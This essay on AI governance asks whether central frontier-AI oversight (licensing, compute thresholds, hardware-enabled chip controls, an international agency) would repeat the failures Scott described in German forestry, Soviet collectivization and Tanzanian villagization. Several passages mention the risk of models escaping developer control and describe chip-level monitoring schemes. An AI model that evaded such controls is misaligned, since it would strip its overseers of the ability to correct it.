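# Could centralized AI safety regimes repeat the failures of high-modernist planning?

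## What high-modernist planning was and what central AI oversight would be

High modernism is the belief that experts can redesign society or nature from above according to a scientific plan. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term to explain why some of the most ambitious state projects of the twentieth century did so much harm to the people they were meant to help. His examples include the collectivization of Soviet farming and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages.

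Under a centralized AI safety regime, one authority decides what artificial intelligence people and companies in its territory may build or release. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Supporters fear that such a model could help someone build a weapon, or escape its developer's control, before anyone outside the company knew what it could do. Critics answer that a central regulator would repeat the old planners' mistakes by seeing too little, applying one rule everywhere and discovering its errors too late. Judging between them requires knowing what the proposed regimes would do and what Scott argued, which is narrower than a general complaint about governments.

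### Legibility and metis

Scott writes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that premodern rulers had only a rough idea of who their subjects were, where they lived or what their fields yielded, so they taxed and conscripted crudely. States addressed this by simplifying a complex reality into categories and numbers that a distant authority could read and act on. Scott calls this simplification legibility. He compares the result to an abridged map that shows only the parts of a society that interest the official reading it.

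Permanent surnames are an everyday example. Scott told their history in a 2010 essay published with Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no surname. To tell two men apart, neighbours added a trade, a place or a father's name. This worked within the village but was nearly useless to a tax collector from elsewhere. In 1427 Florence tried to record the names, wealth, residences, landholdings and ages of all its inhabitants. A third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so the spread of surnames followed the reach of the administration almost exactly. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Western states made a permanent surname a condition of citizenship.

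A measurement backed by state power can also change what it measures. Revolutionary France began to tax houses by their number of doors and windows, a good proxy for size that an assessor could count from outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and Scott writes in Cato Unbound that the effects on rural health lasted about a century. AI regulators also rely on a proxy, compute, which is discussed below.

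Legibility also has benefits. Scott credits the same simplifications with public health programmes, social security and equality before the law. Problems arise when officials treat the simplified picture as complete. They then leave out metis, a Greek word that Scott uses for practical knowledge gained by doing, which is hard to write down or pass on to officials. For example, the captain of a large ship, however skilled on the open sea, hands over control near a major port to a pilot who knows that harbour's currents, sandbars and traffic.

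Scott's best evidence that formal systems need such knowledge is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees slow production to a crawl by following every regulation and doing only what their job descriptions require. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, the equipment manufacturer, workers went back to the engineers' official procedures because they knew that doing so would slow production and lower quality. The written rules had never been enough to run the factory. Scott concedes that unwritten knowledge is often tied to domination and monopoly, and claims only that a formal scheme cannot do without it.

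### Four conditions for disaster

Legibility alone is an ordinary tool of government. Scott argues that the worst episodes of social engineering combined it with three other elements, and that all four are necessary for a full disaster.

The first condition is the administrative ordering of nature and society through the surveys and registers just described. The second is high-modernist ideology, which Scott insists is a faith and not science, because its adherents relied on the prestige of science but abandoned its doubt. It appealed to planners, engineers and architects on the left and the right, who tended to think that an efficient city or farm must look orderly from above. It also suited officials, because large dams and central hubs served their interests. The third condition is an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the design. War,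 revolution and depression favour this because they bring emergency powers. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist.

Without the last two, the first two can be harmless or even useful. Scott thinks high modernists' plans could spur reform where the planners worked in parliamentary systems and had to bargain with organized citizens.

These conditions explain how rulers come to force a bad plan on people who would refuse it. Scott treats why the plan is bad as a separate question, and his answer is the one from the strike, that every plan is schematic and fails to the degree that it ignores or suppresses the informal practices it depends on. With AI, the second argument can apply without the first. A regulator in a democracy with working courts may lack the third and fourth conditions entirely, and so never produce a catastrophe of Scott's kind, but it could still write rules that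 fail because they omit what practitioners know.

### Four rules for planners

At the end of the book Scott offers four rules of thumb that might make planning less prone to disaster:

- Take small steps. Planners should presume that they cannot know the consequences of what they do, make a small move, stand back and observe, and only then plan the next one.
- Favour reversibility. They should prefer interventions that they can easily undo if these turn out to be mistakes.
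- Plan on surprises. The better plan is the one with the most room for the unforeseen, as when a farm scheme prepares land that can grow any of several crops.
- Plan on human inventiveness. Planners should assume that people who join the project later will have, or will develop, the experience to improve its design.

Scott did not build these rules into a theory of good government. The political scientist Henry Farrell, an admirer, argues in *High Modernism made our world* (2024) that the strength of Scott's work is its critique and that its biggest weakness is the lack of a compelling general alternative. That seems right, but the rules are specific enough to judge each AI regime discussed below. For a licensing office, one can ask how large a step its first rule is, how it would withdraw a rule that proved wrong, what happens when a model does something that no test covered, and whether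 developers and outside researchers can help improve the tests.

Scott's rules are an awkward fit here because they concern whether planners can reverse their own interventions. A regulator of a dangerous technology must also consider whether anyone could reverse the harm it failed to stop, and a small, easily undone rule may be too weak to stop that harm.

### Hayek's version of the argument

Half a century earlier, the economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related case in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), arguing that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a steamer about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey such facts to a central board, because statisticians produce totals by combining things whose differences may be crucial to a decision. Hayek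 proposed leaving decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. When tin grows scarce, its price rises, and users economize on it without learning why.

Scott shares Hayek's diagnosis but rejects his remedy of market prices. A price is itself a drastic simplification, and Scott holds that large-scale capitalism standardizes the world as thoroughly as any state does, though for capitalists the simplification must be profitable. The two also have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Hayek's examples are mostly passing facts that one person happens to know, while Scott's metis is a skill that takes years of practice. Hayek's concession that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command the available scientific knowledge may matter more for AI. The strength of his argument against an AI regulator therefore depends on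 how much of AI safety is science and how much is knowledge of local circumstances. His remedy also does not carry over easily to AI, because developers pay no market price for risks that fall on strangers.

### Three kinds of central oversight

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority approves. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes three points at which approval could be required: before training, before the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it), and before customers get access through the developer's own servers. It cites the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as precedents. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a gradual approach in which companies would first notify the government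 of a large training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually need permission. A second check would come before release, when a regulator unhappy with the test results could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. The aim is to prevent models from helping malicious users make cyber or biological weapons, or from escaping human control. Regulators would act in advance because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it.

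The United States has come close to licensing without a licensing law. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, which removed them from public use. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one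 created it. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument fairly well. In October its analyst Adam Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders did not even know which models it covered. This secrecy fits poorly with Scott's fourth rule, since people cannot improve a design they have not seen.

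Compute governance regulates AI through compute, the computing work or equipment that developers use to train and run it. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, about five times the figure the same work gave for OpenAI's GPT-4. Like the French windows, training compute is a proxy. Regulators would rather measure dangerous capabilities, but they can count compute before the model exists. Hardware also has chokepoints, which are single inputs or suppliers through which an authority can control an activity. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and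 59 manufacturers.

Compute governance mainly addresses secret or unauthorized training runs and the chip smuggling that would make them possible. Some methods only monitor chips. An auditor could send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. Other methods would build the control into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would block a very large training run without a cryptographic licence from some authority. If a chip needed a current licence for any use at all, whoever issued the licences could shut it down remotely. The same paper suggests that licences might need signatures from a majority of a group of governments, which would spread that power.

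An international body would deal with problems that no single government can control, such as a dangerous project in a country with weak rules or a race in which each state relaxes its own rules to keep up. Belfield's International AI Agency borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. It would promote research, share benefits, develop safeguards and monitor whether states complied. A companion treaty would bar countries without a certified domestic regime from importing advanced chips. Political interest has grown recently, but so far it has produced calls for a body rather than plans for one. In September, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. In November, the UN Secretary-General,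 António Guterres, asked member states to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

In Belfield's design, control over access to chips enforces the other two kinds of oversight. A company that refuses oversight cannot gather enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country that refuses cannot import them. A mistake about chips, such as a threshold set in the wrong place, would therefore also affect the licence and the treaty.

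### Brittle, adaptive and polycentric

Scott observes that rigid, single-purpose, centralized institutions can be exceptionally efficient as long as their surroundings stay stable and predictable. A regime is brittle if it works while its assumptions hold, fails badly when they do not, and leaves no one able to correct it in time. Belfield acknowledges that compute governance assumes progress will keep coming largely from more compute. Much better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for the whole scheme. A treaty that permanently fixed one FLOP threshold would be brittle in this respect. A regime is adaptive if the people who run it notice its errors and can change its rules before the errors do great harm, for instance by lowering the threshold whenever tests find dangerous abilities in models below it.

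One authority can revise its rules often, and a dozen authorities can all rely on the same flawed test, so central oversight is not always more brittle, though Scott's contrast may suggest it is. Polycentric governance, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied, is rule by several formally independent authorities that have overlapping duties and take account of one another. The national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models and cooperate through an international network, would form such a system if each could reach its own verdict and act on it. If they all adopted the verdict of the best-funded institute, that institute would in practice be the only regulator.

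## Finding what made the historical schemes fail

Whether a central AI regulator would fail as the old planners did depends on why those planners failed, and scholars still disagree about that. Scott's cases differ widely in how quickly they did harm and how much. The damage from German forestry took most of a century to appear, and foresters dispute its extent. Soviet collectivization brought mass famine within four years. The Tanzanian village programme uprooted millions of people but caused far fewer deaths than collectivization.

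### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, German officials feared that they were running out of wood. Felling had degraded many of the old oak and beech forests. A shortage threatened the crown's revenue and might drive peasants to poach firewood on a large scale. Between about 1765 and 1800, mainly in Prussia and Saxony, officials developed a new kind of forestry that aimed for the largest possible constant volume of wood.

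They needed better numbers to plan for that. Foresters had divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year of the trees' growth, and cut one plot a year on the assumption that each would yield the same. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann used a more exact method. According to Scott, Beckmann's assistants walked abreast through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and tagged every tree they passed. They then used the number of nails left to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable timber a standard tree of each size contained. A forester could then closely estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest, using tables based on these figures and some field tests.

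The tables left out undergrowth, fungi, insects and birds. They also left out how people living nearby used the forest to graze animals, make charcoal and gather food and medicines. An incomplete table does little harm by itself. For Scott, the decisive step came when foresters rebuilt the forest to match the tables, clearing the underbrush and planting trees of one species at the same time, in straight rows. They had originally planted Norway spruce to revive exhausted mixed woodland, but the first crop was so profitable that hardly anyone went back to mixed forest.

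That first crop was a great success for decades, since a spruce plantation can take eighty years to mature. It reversed the decline in the wood supply and shortened the wait between harvests. French, British and American foresters copied the method, and only the peasants lost out at once. According to Scott, the commercial trouble came with the second planting. The first spruces lived off soil that the old forest had built up over centuries, and without leaf litter and dead wood that soil was not replenished. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 per cent of its production over two or three generations, and that the damage took about a century to show clearly.

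Foresters' first remedies left the cause in place. They put up nest boxes for the birds that had lived in hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies, but they kept planting a single species of conifer.

### What forestry research says about the decline

The general fall in yields is the weakest part of Scott's account. The first serious evidence for it was a 1923 report that second and third crops of spruce were growing poorly over significant areas of Saxony. Researchers variously blamed insects, air pollution and monoculture. The forester Julian Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, concludes that much of the problem came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. In a later review for the FAO, *Evidence of productivity changes*, he adds that subsequent investigations did not confirm an extensive problem in Germany. The two sources are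 not independent, and both stress how little reliable data exists on successive crops from the same land.

Evidence from other countries suggests that what foresters do between crops matters more than whether they plant one species:

- In South Australia the second crop of pine grew about 30 per cent less than the first. Researchers traced this mainly to burning, which destroyed organic matter, and to weeds. By 1990 foresters had corrected both, and with better planting stock the later crops outgrew the first.
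- In China, Chinese fir lost around 10 per cent between the first and second crops and up to a further 40 per cent between the second and third. Growers there often removed or burned nearly everything left on the ground after felling.
- In Swaziland, Evans measured three successive crops of a single pine species across a 62,000-hectare forest. On most of the land there was no decline at all.

German spruce has been growing faster. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) uses some of the world's oldest experimental plots, including 36 of pure, even-aged spruce. Volume growth in the spruce stands was about 10 per cent higher in 2000 than in 1960. This does not quite refute Scott, because the paper attributes the increase mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, which could be hiding some loss of soil fertility.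 But a 20 to 30 per cent loss on most sites would be hard to hide. *Changes in emission regime for nitrogen and sulfur in Germany* places a second generation of spruce on former hardwood land at Höglwald in Bavaria in the uppermost yield level. That is only one stand, but it ought to be doing badly if decline were the rule.

Scott's claim that uniform forests are fragile holds up better. A storm or beetle that kills one tree in a plantation is likely to kill its neighbours, because they are the same age and species. Pretzsch and colleagues excluded plots damaged by storms or bark beetles, so their growth figures are not evidence against this claim. Spruce now covers almost half of the Czech Republic's forest area, against a natural share of 11 per cent. Its shallow roots cope badly with drought, and *Sap flow and growth response of Norway spruce* describes growing evidence of widespread decline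 as droughts become more common. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), which excerpts Gabriel Popkin's reporting for *Science*, describes a hillside near Schwenda that went from neatly arranged green spruce to bare ground and brambles in four years. Popkin attributes Germany's dieback to climate change. *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* reports that growth across Europe is still above historic levels, though severe droughts increasingly interrupt it.

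So the spruce forests look brittle in the sense given earlier. They did well for generations while the climate stayed within a certain range, then died over large areas when it did not, and nobody can replace an eighty-year-old forest quickly. This is a better lesson for regulators than the one about soil, though it is harder on the planners, since no forester in 1800 could have foreseen the trigger. (The word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, which Scott applies to the worst of the spruce decline, became common in Germany only around 1980, during the alarm over acid rain.)

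Trained foresters writing for their own profession, and not only peasants, had some of the knowledge the planners lacked. Edmund von Berg argued for keeping deciduous woodland in the 1830s and 1840s, and by the 1880s others were warning that monoculture brought disease and poor soil. Owners went on planting spruce because it was profitable. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, points out that by Scott's own account the market drove this failure as much as the state did.

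### Soviet collectivization

At the end of the 1920s the Soviet government wanted grain to feed its growing cities and to export to pay for machinery, but peasants were selling too little at the prices it offered. From late 1929 the government forced about 25 million household farms to merge into collective farms and deported the peasants it classed as rich. The leadership also believed that big mechanized farms were bound to produce more, a faith that Scott traces to America as well as Russia.

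Officials counted what they could observe from a distance, such as the share of households enrolled, the area sown and the grain delivered. Their harvest figures became steadily less accurate. From 1933 statisticians recorded the "biological yield", an estimate of the crop standing in the field, which ignored everything lost in reaping, threshing and transport. This estimate was much higher than the amount that reached the barn, and officials used it when calculating how much each farm owed. The figures also didn't show whether farms had enough seed and fodder left, or how peasants would respond to losing their animals.

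Peasants responded to collectivization by slaughtering their livestock. The Soviet Union lost roughly half of its horses and cattle between 1928 and 1933, when tractors were scarce and horses still did most of the ploughing. The harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor. The state kept collecting grain and exporting some of it while people starved in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the North Caucasus.

In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong reports Scott's judgement that new archival evidence had made the high estimates of around 10 million deaths from collectivization more credible. In their archival study *The Years of Hunger* (2004), the economic historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft put famine deaths at about 5.5 to 6.5 million. The figures may differ partly because a count of all deaths from collectivization would also include deaths from the deportations.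 Davies and Wheatcroft's range is the safer figure for the famine itself.

The government did get a clear early warning. By the start of March 1930, more than half of peasant households had joined collective farms, at least on paper, and the countryside was in revolt. Stalin then published an article blaming overzealous local officials, and so many peasants left that by the summer only about a quarter of households were still in collective farms. The leadership resumed the drive that autumn despite this warning.

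The Soviet government later suppressed the evidence. When the 1937 census found several million fewer people than Stalin had publicly implied, the government annulled it and arrested its organizers. In a 1918 passage that DeLong takes from Scott, Rosa Luxemburg, herself a revolutionary Marxist, had warned that without elections, a free press and open argument, life would die out in every public institution, and with it any means of correcting mistakes.

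The Soviet government corrected collectivization late and piecemeal. A 1935 charter confirmed households' right to farm small plots of their own, but the state kept paying the collective farms very little for their grain until after Stalin died in 1953, and the farms lasted as long as the Soviet Union. One reason is that the leadership did not regard them as a failure. In a passage DeLong quotes, Scott concedes that collectivization gave the state control over what peasants grew, what they earned and how much grain it could take. However well informed a government is, it has little reason to fix a policy that gives it what it wants.

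### Villagization in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, had kinder aims. Most rural Tanzanians lived scattered across the land they farmed. Nyerere argued that they had to live in villages for the country to give them schools, hospitals, clean water and electricity, and for them to share tractors. Joining was mostly voluntary at first. The state made it compulsory in 1973 and had moved five million farmers and their families by 1976, according to DeLong's summary of Scott.

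Officials measured progress by the number of people living in villages. They favoured sites beside all-weather roads, where it was easier to deliver services and collect taxes, and gave much less weight to the soil. Many families ended up on poor or unfamiliar land, or too far from their fields to keep pests and animals off the crops. Crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and cattle disease. The policy was a disaster for herders because their animals now grazed the same ground around a single settlement. Nyerere was also prepared to make farmers plant a set acreage of a particular crop until they saw the benefit themselves.

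Food output fell, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain in the mid-1970s. A drought hit in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the shortfall the moves caused. Scott thinks the state's weakness limited the damage, because people could run away, trade unofficially or delay complying.

The Ruvuma Development Association, in the south-west, had been something like a trial. In the 1960s it brought together a group of villages that farmed communally by choice and ran their own affairs. The ruling party disbanded it in 1969, closing down the best source of information on how such villages might work. Officials launched the compulsory programme four years later.

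Not everyone accepts that the programme failed. A reader who replied to Farrell's post granted that it was chaotic and caused much needless hardship, but argued that it was also one of the main reasons Tanzania holds together as a nation today. This is only a blog comment, but it makes a fair point. Scott judges the villages as places to farm, but Nyerere also meant them to help build a nation, and harvest figures can't show whether they did. Communal farming never spread far and some families gradually moved back to their old land, but many of the villages remained.

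### Lost knowledge or bad incentives

Scott argues that these schemes failed because planners ignored or destroyed practical knowledge. The political theorist Russell Hardin rejected this explanation for the Soviet case in a 2001 review in *The Good Society*, arguing that collectivization failed because of bad incentives, not because planners neglected what locals knew. If the state takes most of the harvest at a token price, a peasant gains almost nothing by working harder, even if the planner knows every field in the country.

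The household plots offer a rough test. The same people farmed them, in the same district and with the same skills, as farmed the collective fields. The plots took up only a few per cent of the sown land, yet they supplied a large part of the country's meat, milk, eggs and vegetables. Families kept or sold what they grew on the plots, so Hardin's explanation predicts that they would be more productive there. The test is imperfect because families also decided what to plant and when, which left them freer to use what they knew, and they chose the crops that do best with close attention. Still, incentives seem to explain more of the Soviet failure than knowledge does.

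Tanzania, by contrast, suggests that the problem was lost local knowledge rather than poor incentives. A family growing its own food has every incentive to grow it well, wherever the government puts it. But when families moved, their years of experience with one patch of soil and its pests lost its usefulness, and a better price for maize would not have fixed that.

In the German forests, the two problems are hard to separate. An owner who planted spruce could expect to pass on the profits of the first crop, while any trouble with the second would fall on a great-grandchild. The scheme could therefore have failed even if the owners had understood the risks.

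Hardin's and Scott's explanations are also less opposed than they look. In DeLong's account, Hayek argued against the socialist planners that a central board could not give people on the spot the incentives or flexibility to use what they know. If people lack either a reason or permission to use their knowledge, it helps a planner no more than if it had been lost.

### Whether Scott's argument is Hayek's

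DeLong's main complaint is that Scott wrote a Hayekian book without admitting it. He counts six entries for Hayek in Scott's index and none for Ludwig von Mises, who made the case against central planning in 1920. DeLong suspects that Scott feared being taken for a free-market conservative. His more substantial objection is that Scott's claim that markets standardize the world as destructively as states do is undemonstrated at best. He argues that people bought tasteless tomatoes, bred for machine picking, because they were cheap. He also argues that modern firms are full of practical skill, such as the flick of the wrist a cashier uses at the scanner or what a pilot learns over hours in a simulator. A company that tries to design jobs that don't need this skill usually fails, and a competitor that values its workers takes over the business.

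Farrell replies that markets depend on shared standards as well as prices. Strangers need those standards to trade over long distances, but standards discard local knowledge just as an official's categories do. Farrell's best example is lending, where credit scores and ratings replaced the judgement of bank managers who knew their borrowers personally. The change let many more people borrow but lost some of what the managers had known. In October 2007, as the American mortgage market was collapsing, Farrell observed that lenders' measures had plainly failed to describe the risks.

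In the mortgage example, many competing firms made the same mistake without a central planner, because they trusted the same kind of number. The competition that DeLong relies on corrects errors when rivals do things differently, but it corrects much less when they all use the same measure.

In *Markets and Metis*, Reamer (2024) finds Hayek and Scott closer on theory than either side of this quarrel suggests. Hayek praised prices for conveying only essential information, and Reamer adds that deciding what counts as essential can be a political question. Shoppers can't tell from the price of supermarket eggs, for example, how the hens lived. Hayek mostly wanted society to make use of scattered knowledge, whereas Scott also wanted practical skills to survive, and competition can wipe out a skill just as a decree can. Reamer thinks the basic disagreement is about the factual question of whether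 competitive markets stay competitive or fall under the control of large, politically connected firms.

Scott later said something similar in a 2010 online exchange about the book with libertarian critics, which Reamer quotes. He called the Hayekian case a strong one for small owners in competitive markets, but objected to markets in which differences in power turn a free choice into an offer that people can't refuse. He also complained that capitalist firms constantly try to escape competition through lobbying, collusion and legal manoeuvre. Scott returned to the book again in 2021 in "Further Reflections", which ended a symposium on it in the journal *Polity*.

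For the three cases, the useful part of Hayek's argument is about people's ability to leave. Reamer cites Hayek's view that an organization is likely to do good as long as people join it voluntarily and it must adapt or fail. A Soviet peasant could not leave for a better-run farm once the state had closed off the alternatives, and a Tanzanian family could do so only by breaking the law. The planners therefore never lost people to better-run rivals.

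None of this shows how often central plans fail. The political scientist David Laitin admired Scott's book but called it "a product of undisciplined history" in a 1999 review. He complained that Scott selected the evidence and made little effort to weigh contrary cases, which is easy to do with all of history to choose from. DeLong makes the same point when he asks why Scott began with German forests, when systematic experiments in the English agricultural revolution had produced sustainable crop rotations a century or so earlier.

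Laitin's criticism seems right. Scott's cases are a collection of failures, so they can show how plans go wrong, but not that central plans usually go wrong. They also can't show that the features they share caused the failures, because successful plans may have had the same features.

### A central programme that worked

Smallpox eradication is a good check because few programmes in history have had a more centralized aim. The World Health Organization (WHO) set one goal for the whole world and in 1967 began an intensified campaign in every country where the disease still spread. Smallpox was then killing perhaps two million people a year.

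The smallpox campaign also started with a numerical target. Countries were supposed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of their people, on the theory that the disease would then run out of people to infect. The problem with this had already appeared in India, where vaccinators had reported enormous totals since 1962 but smallpox kept spreading. This was partly because they repeatedly vaccinated the people who were easiest to reach, such as schoolchildren, so the totals were little help in finding who was still unprotected.

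The alternative to mass vaccination came out of a vaccine shortage in eastern Nigeria in December 1966. The American doctor William Foege did not have enough for a mass campaign, so he asked missionaries, who kept in touch by radio, to send runners to the villages and report every smallpox case they found. The team then vaccinated the people around each case, and those in places where infected people were likely to travel next. Within about six months smallpox had disappeared from the region, although the team had vaccinated fewer than half of the people living there.

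The WHO's plans had always included some surveillance, but results like Foege's made it central to the campaign. Under this approach, known as surveillance and containment, the campaign tracked the number of outbreaks and treated vaccinations only as a means of ending them. In the autumn of 1973, health workers in India began searching house by house, and their first searches found about ten thousand cases that the official reports had missed. This looked terrible for the programme, but its managers responded by searching more often, and later they paid rewards to anyone who reported a case. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

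This campaign differed from the three failures in several ways. The managers changed their measure when it stopped tracking the disease. They paid people to report bad news, whereas Stalin's government arrested people who did. A doctor in the field could try a different method in one region, and headquarters adopted it because it worked. Symptoms appeared about two weeks after infection, so a team that had missed someone soon found out. The WHO could not command governments, which ran their own national programmes, so it had to persuade them.

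Good management helped eradicate smallpox, but the disease was also an unusually convenient problem. It has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognize, and one dose of a cheap, stable vaccine protects for years. The absence of coercion cannot explain the success, because the historian Paul Greenough has documented vaccinators in South Asia breaking into homes and vaccinating people by force in the last years of the campaign.

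The WHO's campaign against malaria, which overlapped with its smallpox programme, began in 1955 and relied on a standard plan of spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Its planners thought they already had the tools they needed and let research decline. Mosquitoes became resistant, and in 1969 the WHO gave up on global eradication as a near-term goal. Donald Henderson, who led the smallpox programme, blamed the malaria campaign's failure on its rigidity and took care not to repeat it. Malaria is much harder to eradicate than smallpox, so management may account for only part of the difference. But both campaigns had one worldwide goal and one central office, so centralization alone cannot explain why only one of them succeeded.

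### Five ways to fail

The cases support five distinct mechanisms, some much more strongly than others.

- Officials mistake a measure for the thing it stands for. The Soviet "biological yield" is the deadliest example and the German timber tables are the most literal, since foresters remade the forest in their image. The early smallpox targets had the same flaw, which suggests that nearly every large programme will start with it and that the important thing is whether anyone can replace the measure.
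- Those in charge silence feedback. The evidence here is mostly Soviet, above all the suppressed census. The closure of the Ruvuma villages in Tanzania is a milder case. German forestry does not fit, because critics published their warnings freely and owners ignored them.
- Planners go to full scale without a trial. This describes both collectivization and compulsory villagization, each of which reached most of the countryside within a few years. The foresters did begin with sample plots, but a trial has to run for as long as the harm takes to appear, which for spruce could be a century.
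- The step is irreversible, or nearly so. The dead of the Soviet famine are the plainest case, followed by the slaughtered herds. A plantation on the wrong site ties up the land for decades. Villagization was easier to undo, and some families undid it by walking home.
- People have no reason to make the plan work, or good reason to let it fail. Hardin's reading of collectivization is the main support for this, along with the forest owners who took the profit from the first crop and left the second to their heirs. Better information would not have been enough in either case, because the people who could have acted on it did not stand to gain.

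## Testing whether the comparison with AI oversight holds

Critics of central AI oversight rarely spell out the whole comparison with the old planners, and Scott is seldom their starting point. Assembled from their writings, the argument has five premises:

1. A central authority cannot learn enough about AI, or about how people use it, to write good rules.
2. Everyone must follow the same rules, so the authority's mistakes become everyone's mistakes.
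3. Central control gives too much power to the authority and to the few developers it approves.
4. The people who hold this power will not correct their mistakes in time.
5. Society can keep the harm from AI tolerable without central control.

A centralized AI safety regime would probably fail as the high-modernist schemes did, and would do more harm than having no such regime.

The historical cases provide evidence about the first four premises but hardly any about the fifth. If Nyerere had left Tanzanian farmers where they were, they would have gone on farming. Critics of AI regulation have more to prove, because even if the first four premises are all true, a flawed regime might still be better than none.

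### What a regulator can know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a good case for the first premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to write a convincing email to an employee of a large company. Reading the employee's public posts and drafting a friendly message are innocent tasks. Only the attacker's plan, which the model has no access to, makes them part of a crime. A rule about models will therefore either block ordinary marketing or miss the fraud. Email filters and security training work better because they operate where the attack arrives. This is close to Hayek's point about knowledge of particular circumstances.

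Official categories can be crude too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law labelling all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk would put software that only reads scanned forms in the same category as software that makes important decisions.

A regulator is better placed when the question concerns the model itself. Whether a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen depends little on who is asking, and a small group of specialists can test for it. This is closer to the scientific knowledge that Hayek thought experts might command. But experts have so far reached little consensus on which harms to regulate or how, according to Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They criticize computer scientists for proposing measures that may be illegal and lawyers for proposing rules that may be technically impossible.

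A state that knows too little also fails. Replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), DeLong pointed out that a state cannot restrain bandits or local notables if it knows little about its own society. In AI, the notables are the big developers, and a regulator that gave up on measuring them would know only what they chose to reveal. The first premise is therefore a good reason to keep regulators out of most decisions about how people use AI, but a much weaker reason to stop them from examining frontier models.

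### One rule for everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands. Governments can pursue it through export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications run on the same few approved models, one flaw exposes them all, much as shared flaws let worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A government that relies on nobody else having a model also has no other defence if someone steals the weights. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could cause instability. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

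These are good objections to relying on nonproliferation alone, but a government can license models and also protect its hospitals' computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay before release can give defenders time to prepare. They worry that officials who trust the restriction will neglect the defences.

The comparison with the old planners is weak for bans on dangerous acts, because forbidding an act is different from redesigning daily life. Stalin's government told peasants how to live and work. A rule against releasing models that can help build a weapon restricts only a few companies, and leaves them free to build other models however they like. If the ban is a mistake, everyone loses the same benefits, but unlike the owners of spruce plantations, they don't all end up with the same hidden weakness.

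The difference shrinks if the authority starts prescribing methods. An agency that accepted only one training technique or one safety test would risk a correlated error, a mistake that many parties make at once because they share a rule, a test or an authority.

### Power over AI and power over its developers

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard makes the fullest argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It began as a critical review of a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models.

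Howard points out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, is harmless. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service built on it. People inside the approved companies keep full access, so they can study the model, retrain it and use it to build better ones. If AI becomes very powerful, they gain a huge advantage over everyone else. Anyone who wants power will then try to steal the model, train another, or take over the organizations in control. The licensing board, which decides who may have the technology, could become the most powerful group in the world. If AI does not become that powerful, Howard thinks the rules are at worst unnecessary and good for established companies.

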